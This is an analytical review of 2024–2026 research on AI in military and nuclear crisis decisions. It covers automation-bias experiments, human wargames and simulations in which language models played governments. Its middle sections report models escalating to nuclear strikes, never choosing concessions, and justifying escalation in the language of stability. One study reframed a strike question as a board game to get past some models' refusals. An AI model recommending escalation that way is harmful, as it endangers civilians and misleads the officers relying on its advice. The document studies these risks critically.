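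In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, summarised in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 62% of 42 specialists in nuclear and related weapons ranked automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks. The same share ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three. The survey shows how many of these specialists worry about automation bias, but not how often it occurs when people are under pressure.

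### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Experiments provide better evidence on that, though their tasks are much simpler than a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the largest, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail.

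Participants practised on five images and learned whether each answer was right. They then had ten or seven seconds to identify each of ten new aircraft with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also said that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

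| What varied | Share of answers changed after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Participant's knowledge and experience of AI | 20% at the lowest level, 25% at the peak, 16% at the highest |
| Practice score | Over 25% with no correct answers, 18% with a perfect score |
| Description of the AI, for participants with a perfect practice score | 16% if still in testing, about 20% if extensively tested |
| Difficulty | About 3.5 percentage points higher for the harder images |

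Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who know almost nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little rely on it most, and those who know a lot are more selective.

However, changing an answer on an AI's advice can be reasonable rather than a sign of automation bias. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice images right, or 53%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is practically guessing has a good reason to switch on hearing that well-tested software disagrees.

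Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. IST's players, by contrast, preferred human sources even though they doubted that the AI had been well tested.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents to the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To isolate automation bias, they analysed answers on easier images for which the AI gave wrong advice. After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the survey respondents.

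The cadets also sensibly gave more weight to well-tested advisers, changing their answers almost twice as often for them as for advisers still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference (6.5% against 6.1%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be responsible, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public. The researchers adjusted for this difference, as well as for age, sex and knowledge of AI. They could not separate the effect of West Point from that of the date, because the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later.

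The paper also appears to strongly support IST's finding. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and followed wrong advice in only 3.9%. For the public, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%. On these figures, under-trust would be by far the more common mistake.

The 44.4% is probably misleading, though. Each cadet saw five easier images, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about

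236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so their total seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. They counted advice as followed only when a cadet changed an answer. A cadet who was right to begin with, heard the AI agree and sensibly did nothing would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers do acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The result for wrong advice is more reliable. If anything, it understates the difference between the groups, because the more accurate cadets would have been right at first more often, which gave wrong advice more chances to mislead them.

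*Black Box Warfare* (2026), to which the security writer Schneier (2026) drew attention in *AI for Military Support*, found clearer signs of under-trust among serving personnel. Its two experiments tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

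That contrasts with reports from the war in Gaza. Rautenbach repeats an account by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that staff sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target chosen by an AI system called Lavender, but notes that the account remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer could approve targets quickly because the rules allowed it, without particularly trusting the software, and an experiment on individual trust would not detect this.

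In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. This too suggests that it is more useful to ask which system officers would trust, for what purpose and under whose supervision, than whether they trust AI in general.

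People may also ignore AI advice. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra put participants in simulated battlefield scenes in 2024 and asked them whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The team later questioned the common assumption that military personnel will pay attention to such tools once they have them.

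### What might reconcile the results

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. IST's players discussed how far they trusted a system, while survey participants had to keep or change an answer. Someone who criticises an algorithm for an hour might still follow it with only seconds to decide.

Familiarity with AI explains a little more. IST brought together officials who knew little about AI and researchers who knew a great deal, and in Horowitz and Kahn's survey people at both of these levels relied on AI less than those in between. But reliance at the highest level of knowledge was only nine percentage points below the peak, a difference too small to make an over-trusting group sceptical. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it does not show how training would change a particular official, though it gives some reason to worry that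 a short briefing on AI could make a wary official too confident.

The evidence on stakes does not fit Aguirre's argument well. The Israeli personnel became more averse to the algorithm when more civilians were at risk, and IST's players were most uneasy about the tool that dealt with escalation. In targeting, however, someone who rejects the AI's advice can usually hold fire, which feels safe. A leader who ignores a warning of incoming missiles may lose the ability to retaliate, and perhaps a capital city. High stakes could therefore make people reject a recommendation to attack but accept a warning that they are under attack. None of these studies compared responses to the two kinds of advice.

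Time pressure is a more promising explanation. Participants in the aircraft survey relied on advice slightly more when the task was harder, but in the harder task they both had less time and saw less of the aircraft, so the effect may not come from time alone. IST's players had time for long discussions about bias and data, whereas CNA estimated that a leader facing a missile attack would have 15 to 25 minutes. The exercise therefore did not test the time pressure under which Aguirre and Shanahan expect people to defer to the machine.

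The players' role probably mattered as well, because they were advisers who could ask for more evidence and whose job included deciding whether to adopt the AI. An officer at a console has no such choice, and neither did the Patriot crews whom the Army had trained to trust their software. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that staff can make the same errors without any personal bias if their military instructs them to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves. Officials who distrust AI might therefore delay its adoption, but their distrust would not protect the operators who use it later from these errors.

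Time pressure and role both seem more important than familiarity, but this judgement comes from comparing very different studies. Researchers could test it directly and fairly simply by giving every team the same warning with the same record of accuracy, telling half that it came from software and half that it came from an analyst, and allowing some teams 15 minutes and others two hours. They could also vary the display for the same satellite picture. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected".

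### When the rival has the AI

A total of 29 players in CSIS's two crisis games had to deal with a rival's AI that they might know little about. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Carnegie Corporation supported the games.

Players ran Green State, a nuclear power allied with the small Orange State. Purple State, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. Both nuclear powers had a second-strike capability, meaning they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. The designers scripted Purple to escalate in every round and did not tell the players. They call this a "1.5-sided" game. It lacks the interaction of a game with two live teams, but every player faces the same provocations, so their choices are easier to compare.

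CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. The groups had the same map, military balance and objectives. The only difference was that one group knew the extent of Purple's AI capabilities.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers and perhaps 20 of Orange's personnel. Players picked a military response and chose which part of Purple's network of sensors, communications, computers and weapons to affect. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In the second and third rounds,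 players also rated the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose in the first round, in how escalatory those responses were, in the parts of Purple's network they attacked or in the nuclear risk they perceived. In the third round, however, players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited conventional strikes, while those who did not know about it chose a more aggressive conventional response and argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using greater force to make up for what they did not know. CSIS suggests that this could be a new route to inadvertent escalation, in which a government tests a rival's forces to find out what the rival's algorithms can do.

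In discussion, players in both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple but feared that its AI might misread the extra aircraft and satellites as preparation for an attack. Some who did not know the extent of Purple's AI warned that cutting its communications could make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with old information. Players in the group that knew discussed attacking Purple's decision-making software to slow the crisis, but were reluctant to hit its data centres, which may share a site with civilian power and telecommunications.

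### How far the CSIS games improve on earlier ones

CSIS criticised earlier claims that AI makes crises more dangerous for relying on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and "illustrative wargames" designed more to give perspective than to evaluate strategy. Wong's East Asian game at RAND and IST's exercise both fit that last description. CSIS's own exercise, which assigned players at random and changed only one piece of intelligence, came much closer to what League and Dawson call an analytic game.

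But 29 players are too few to support a finding of no effect, because AI could have a large effect on behaviour and still go unnoticed. Suppose the players were split almost evenly and decided independently. If 20% of one group chose an aggressive option, about 70% of the other would have to choose it for CSIS to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In fact, the players in each room discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent.

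The one significant difference needs similar caution. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge had no effect on anything and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would still come out significant is

1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26.

The players' arguments make the result more credible than a number alone would, but the third round should be repeated with new groups before a government bases its intelligence priorities on it.

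The CSIS games could not test the view that AI is inherently escalatory, although CSIS says its results run contrary to it. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and a comparison would need a third group whose rival had none, which CSIS proposes for future work. The games also could not produce a "flash war" in which machines react to one another faster than people can intervene, because people made all of Green's decisions and Purple's were scripted.

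Green State was assured of a second-strike capability from the start, which may also have calmed the players. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident that they could retaliate after an attack. A government with a small or vulnerable arsenal might react quite differently to learning that its rival had AI of unknown strength, particularly if it feared that the AI could find its mobile missiles or submarines.

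## Language models and human experts in crisis wargames, 2024–2026

CSIS's crisis games had human players, but other researchers have let language models play every government. Analysts could read the rules that RAND's automated players followed in the 1980s, but nobody wrote out the rules that a language model follows, so researchers have to run it many times and count its actions. The first results were alarming, and there is now a dispute about whether the models or the games are the cause.

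### Eight countries played by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) created eight fictional countries and had one language model play all of them for 14 simulated days. They gave each country a history and goals loosely based on those of real states, and some countries' goals included changing the world order. They told the model that its actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

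Each day, every country could message the others and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model, GPT-3.5, acted as umpire and described the consequences, and no person reviewed the moves.

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Their simulations began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack.

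Each action received an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Because one severe action could add so many points, a high average could mean either that every country was arming steadily or that one country had launched a missile in one run.

All five models escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern, and most did so even in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. The models tended to enter arms races, but nuclear attacks were rare. Some of the models' written reasons were based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

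All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results. Each game also contained eight copies of the same model. If a model tends to respond to an arms purchase with a bigger one, eight copies will escalate in response to one another, and the game may overstate how much the model would escalate against human players.

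### Calming the players

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations reran the quiet opening to see whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

The researchers first lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Cutting it from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. They then restored the temperature and told the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it moved, which reduced the score to 2.76. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

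Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Their results show that the earlier scores were not a fixed property of the models, but the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less steeply. The de-escalation instruction also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had averaged 0.08 per country per game, or about six attacks across eight countries and ten games. Those six could have come from just one or two games.

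The remedy also depends on who writes the prompt. If one sentence about de-escalation can halve the escalation score, a sentence about victory might double it. Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model keep to its most likely answers, which helps only if those answers are less escalatory.

### Experts and simulated experts in the Taiwan Strait

These results don't show whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues, a Stanford group that shares two members with Rivera's, gave the same crisis to human teams and to language models. The latest version of their study has 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in earlier versions.

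The teams advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which many small Chinese militia boats confronted an American carrier group near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect the lives of US service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The teams recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained.

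In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China then, again at random, either sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo, and the teams recommended a response. The two moves together offered 21 possible actions.

China's attitude changed what the human teams did. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect, so accuracy figures may not make commanders more careful. But if half of the 48 teams heard that the weapon was accurate, the experiment was likely to detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more.

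In each simulated game, one model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o) wrote a discussion among six experts and then stated the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

These figures may overstate how closely the models matched people, because "about as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. For an action that half the human teams chose, the researchers could easily have missed a gap of up to about 25 percentage points. The count also treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 matched people on the most actions, yet it was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon fire automatically.

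The models were more aggressive than people in some choices but not in others. In the first move, all three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon, but only for targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely than the human teams to increase domestic weapons production.

When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels and used the AI weapon more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. The first priority, protecting American lives, may have led the models to shoot early. A staff officer who writes a similar list for a real system could unintentionally get the same result.

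The simulated discussions were poor. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony", and telling the model that all the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real team can change its decision because one member refuses to give in, so a simulated team is a bad guide to how a forceful adviser would affect a group.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with students rather than experts. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, received the briefings and menus of actions from four classroom simulations, one of them about a dispute over Greenland. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, and the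 models did little better than that in the second round.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models still explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. An official who judged the models by the tone of their explanations would have missed the escalation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported much higher rates of nuclear escalation in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while Beta had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

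On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move in advance. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the numerical values Payne had assigned to them.

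Any action from nuclear signalling upwards had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the action was unintended.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a slightly lower option. In one of those accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities.

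| Model | Share of its games at or above "tactical use" | Share at or above "strategic threat" | Share in strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use counts every action with a value of 450 or more, including two threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950. A model that went straight to such a threat would be counted as having used a tactical weapon even if nobody had fired one. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before any nuclear use. If all three occurred in separate games in which no weapon was ever used, the share would drop from 20 games out of 21 to 17, or 81%. The counts also appear to include accidents, as they do for strategic war. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models chose to fire, though nuclear use was still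 very common in these games.

### How the rules rewarded escalation

The winner in these games was the side that gained enough territory or, in games with a deadline, held more of it at the end. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap. Leaving out some refinements, if Alpha's action has the value a and Beta's the value b, Alpha's gain in a turn is

k × (a − b),

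where k is a positive constant. Whatever Beta does, Alpha gains more by choosing a higher a. Suppose Beta launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. If Alpha does the same, the border stays where it is. If Alpha uses a tactical nuclear weapon, at 450, it gains territory in proportion to a gap of 370.

Nuclear combat destroyed both sides' forces, and strategic threats gained little territory until one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. However, civilian deaths did not count against the winner.

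No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne calls this result "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also explain it more simply, since a concession lowered a and lost territory without obliging the other side to give anything back.

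Deadlines strengthened the incentive to escalate. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. In one deadline game, a contest over minerals, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. A real government would still have to face retaliation the next day. The deadline games also had more desperate scenarios, and in one the players read that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that this makes the effect of the deadline hard to separate from that of the scenario.

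The rules did not force escalation, however. In a scenario about the credibility of alliances, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats within 16 turns of the same scenario. Payne reasonably takes such contrasts as evidence that the models themselves differ.

### Training text or goals

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) trace the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. There is much less writing about how to end a nuclear war early or accept defeat. A model trained on this material would have seen far more examples of reasoning towards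 escalation than away from it.

Panda and Reddie also consider it a category error to treat games played only by language models as a way to study war. They see wargaming as a method for studying human judgement, and think model-only games provide data about the models.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect instead that the design of the games leads AI players to escalate. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, setting their own aims and describing their moves in their own words. The players avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms,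 and the players used nuclear weapons.

If training text were enough to cause escalation, escalation should have appeared in the first two versions too. But League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to settle the matter. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because the players had neither a set goal nor a menu.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides a stronger test of the training-text explanation. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country against one without nuclear weapons. They were told that the leadership expected to win, and that a launch would bring immediate victory with no retaliation. In one scenario, the country was already about to win, so a nuclear strike was unnecessary. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 of their English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did,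 although it launched in 90% of runs in which its side was losing.

Some of the models that hesitated in English launched much less often in Japanese. Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same English prompt and varied only the language it had to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and in 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs and lost lives, neither of which was in the prompt. This fits the idea that a model draws on what people have written about nuclear weapons, and that Japanese writing about them differs from English writing.

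The evidence is not conclusive. Using French also cut Sonnet's launches to zero when the strike was unnecessary, while Gemini Pro 3.1 launched every time in French and in only 13% of runs in Japanese. Telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, so the models are sensitive to much smaller changes than a new language. Touchent also presented the task as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

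*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for language models, provides further evidence that rules affect outcomes. Under the original rules, all 18 completed matches ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers made bases easier to capture, among other changes, 28 of 36 matches (78%) did. Few models tried to win by conquest with conventional forces, even though this was now quicker, taking about 12 turns on average compared with 19 for a nuclear victory, so they were not simply following the incentives.

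### The same model in three tests

Comparing the games gives some support to League and Dawson. The largest recent study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision software for the US government. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and eight models chose from five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

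| Study | Goal | Moves | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | National aims, some of them ambitious | Menu of 27 | Rare |
| Payne | Gain territory | Menu of 30 | Up to 95% of games |
| Touchent | Win | Scale from 0 to 10 | From none to all runs, depending on model and scenario |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state in a crisis | Menu of 5 | Under 2% of answers |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Players set their own | Free text | None |
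| League and Dawson, third version | Red must resolve the dispute on its terms | Free text | Yes |

Choosing actions from a menu does not seem to cause nuclear use by itself, since nuclear use was rare in the benchmark. League and Dawson's players responded in free text and still used nuclear weapons once Red had its objective. The high rates of nuclear use come from games in which a player had to win something.

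GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers in the benchmark, reached Payne's tactical level in 9 of 14 games, and launched in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs. Part of the gap between the first two figures arises because a game offers many chances to escalate. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns, the chance that it would do so at least once in an 11-turn game, about the average length with a deadline, would be

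1 − 0.98^11 ≈ 0.20.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in every game with a deadline, so repetition alone does not explain the difference. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the design of the tests.

In the benchmark, the models still threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues fear that software that suggests such threats so readily could help make them seem normal. For 24% of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some of its five runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

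Which country the models advised affected their answers more than alarming language did. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may reflect their real policies, and the researchers do not call it bias.

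They also added "none of the above" to a sample of questions to check whether the menu kept the models from giving other answers. The models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Their alternatives mostly combined the original options or attached conditions to them, and only one of the 40 offered across all topics had a nuclear element. A menu may therefore remove some nuance, but there is little sign that it changes whether these models favour nuclear weapons.

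### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose running one scenario with one fixed version of one model. Players would be given a goal in half the games and choose their own in the other half. Within each half, some players would pick moves from a menu and others would write them freely. League and Dawson think a few hundred games would be enough.

This would separate the effect of goals from the effect of menus, but it could not show how much the results depend on the model, because every game would use the same one. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a single model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They leave the comparison of models to a later study, but including several from the start would be better. The table uses invented rates of nuclear use to show how the explanations would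 differ.

| If the cause is | Own goals, free text | Own goals, menu | Set goal, free text | Set goal, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 5% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| The menu | 5% | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| A goal and a menu together | 5% | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| The model: one prone to escalate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The model: one that is not | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With 100 games in each cell, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points between any two cells. Testing four models would require 1,600 games, far too many for a human wargame but manageable for software.

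To keep the comparison fair, the menu should consist of moves that models wrote in earlier free-text games. Otherwise, it might offer nuclear options that no player would have thought of. People who do not know which version they are reading should classify the free-text moves. The umpire's rules also need to vary, because "resolve the dispute on your terms" may have a different effect depending on whether escalation wins territory. *The Prompt War* (2025), which studied how an AI decides on military intervention, systematically varied seven features of a scenario, and the same approach would work here.

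Even this design would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because every model was trained on much of the same strategic literature. To test it, researchers could take a model whose weights they can modify and further train one copy on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first copy escalated less when both were instructed to win, training text would be at least part of the cause.

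The existing evidence already makes a single cause unlikely, because Touchent's models all had the same instruction to win and still behaved very differently.

### From the model's move to the officer's decision

Rivera and colleagues think armed forces are more likely to use a language model as an adviser than to let it command, and that this is safer, but they warn that people may come to follow its advice with little thought. Whether a model that escalates on its own would lead officers to escalate depends on two further quantities, which none of these games measured together.

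Let h be the share of crises in which officers would escalate without advice, and m the share in which the model recommends escalation. When they disagree, suppose the officers switch to the model's view in a share f of cases. Some switches add an escalation and others remove one, and the two kinds of disagreement differ in frequency by m − h. The share of crises in which advised officers escalate is therefore

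h + f × (m − h).

A model's advice increases escalation only if the model recommends escalation more often than officers would choose it themselves, and if officers sometimes follow the advice. Suppose officers would escalate in 10% of crises and the model recommends it in 95%. If officers switch to the model's recommendation in 8% of disagreements, roughly the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft, they would escalate in about 17% of crises. If they switch in half of disagreements, they would escalate in about 53%. If the model recommended escalation in only 2% of crises, its advice would slightly reduce escalation at either switching rate.

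Estimates of m from studies of models playing alone range from under 2% to nearly 100%, depending on the study's design. These estimates may not apply to a model acting as an adviser. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) therefore also varied the role, telling the model either that it advised a president or that its recommendations would take effect without question. Lamparth and colleagues measured both h and m for particular actions, but their human teams never saw the model's choices. The studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues had no human players.

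Officers may also accept some kinds of advice more readily than others. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* resisted recommendations to strike when many civilians were at risk. Suppose officers would escalate in 30% of crises on their own, and a model recommends escalation in 50%, independently of what the officers would choose. If, when they disagree with the model, they accept 10% of its recommendations to escalate and half of its recommendations for restraint, they would escalate in 26% of crises. That is slightly less often than without the model, even though the model recommends escalation more often than they would choose it themselves.

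In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. Favourable ratings of an adviser may therefore reveal little about its effect on decisions. Participants may have ignored the advice, or it may have matched what they would have done anyway. Deciding on a charitable donation is also very different from making decisions in a missile crisis.

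The formula leaves out influence that comes before the recommendation. An officer might ask a model to draft three courses of action, reject the one it recommends and still choose an attack because all three were attacks. A sycophantic model might give an officer who favours a strike better arguments for it. The officer also writes the model's instructions. If League and Dawson are right about goals, telling a model to find a way to win the dispute could lead it to recommend escalation when it would otherwise have suggested talks. The officer might then mistake that advice for an independent judgement.

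Testing this requires a wargame with officers and a model on the same side. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), NATO defence attachés instead played against an AI-run opponent. In a suitable experiment, each team would record its preferred response before receiving any advice. One group would then get advice from a model told to win, another from the same model told to set out the options, and a third would only get more time to think. Comparing the first and final choices would show how often officers switch, and in which direction.

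## People working with and against AI in exercises, 2024–2026

The US Air Force has paired officers with AI in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The officers planned attacks and other missions but did not decide whether to escalate a crisis, and the organisers mainly wanted to know how much time software could save. Two games at George Mason University in Virginia dealt more directly with escalation. In one, an AI and a group of people separately managed a crisis over Taiwan for the United States. In the other, an AI played Russia against military officers from NATO countries.

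### Who took part in the DASH trials

The operators were mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets. According to Joint Base San Antonio, before the trials people did almost all the work of building a battle plan, and their software only displayed information. During each two-week trial, companies wrote software in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, watched battle managers use it in simulated combat and then revised it.

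The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team led the trials. Its main research partner was the Air Force Research Laboratory, a government laboratory and therefore neither an FFRDC nor a UARC. The laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. MITRE, which runs an FFRDC, was less directly involved. The Air Force built its digital model of battle management in an environment based on a MITRE tool, AFCEA reported. The model divides command and control into 52 choices, and each trial in 2025 dealt with one of its functions.

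| Trial | What the software had to do | What the Air Force reported |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object | Teams decided seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds and 30 times as many options |
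| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people; 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |
| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, according to one captain |
| DASH, July 2026 | Support a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | Faster decisions and less mental effort, without figures |

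Most of these results come from Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer who quotes the organisers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the first trial, American and Canadian battle managers played one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software came second, practice may account for some of the improvement, as it may in RAND's board game with robotic vehicles.

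### Six thousand solutions in an hour

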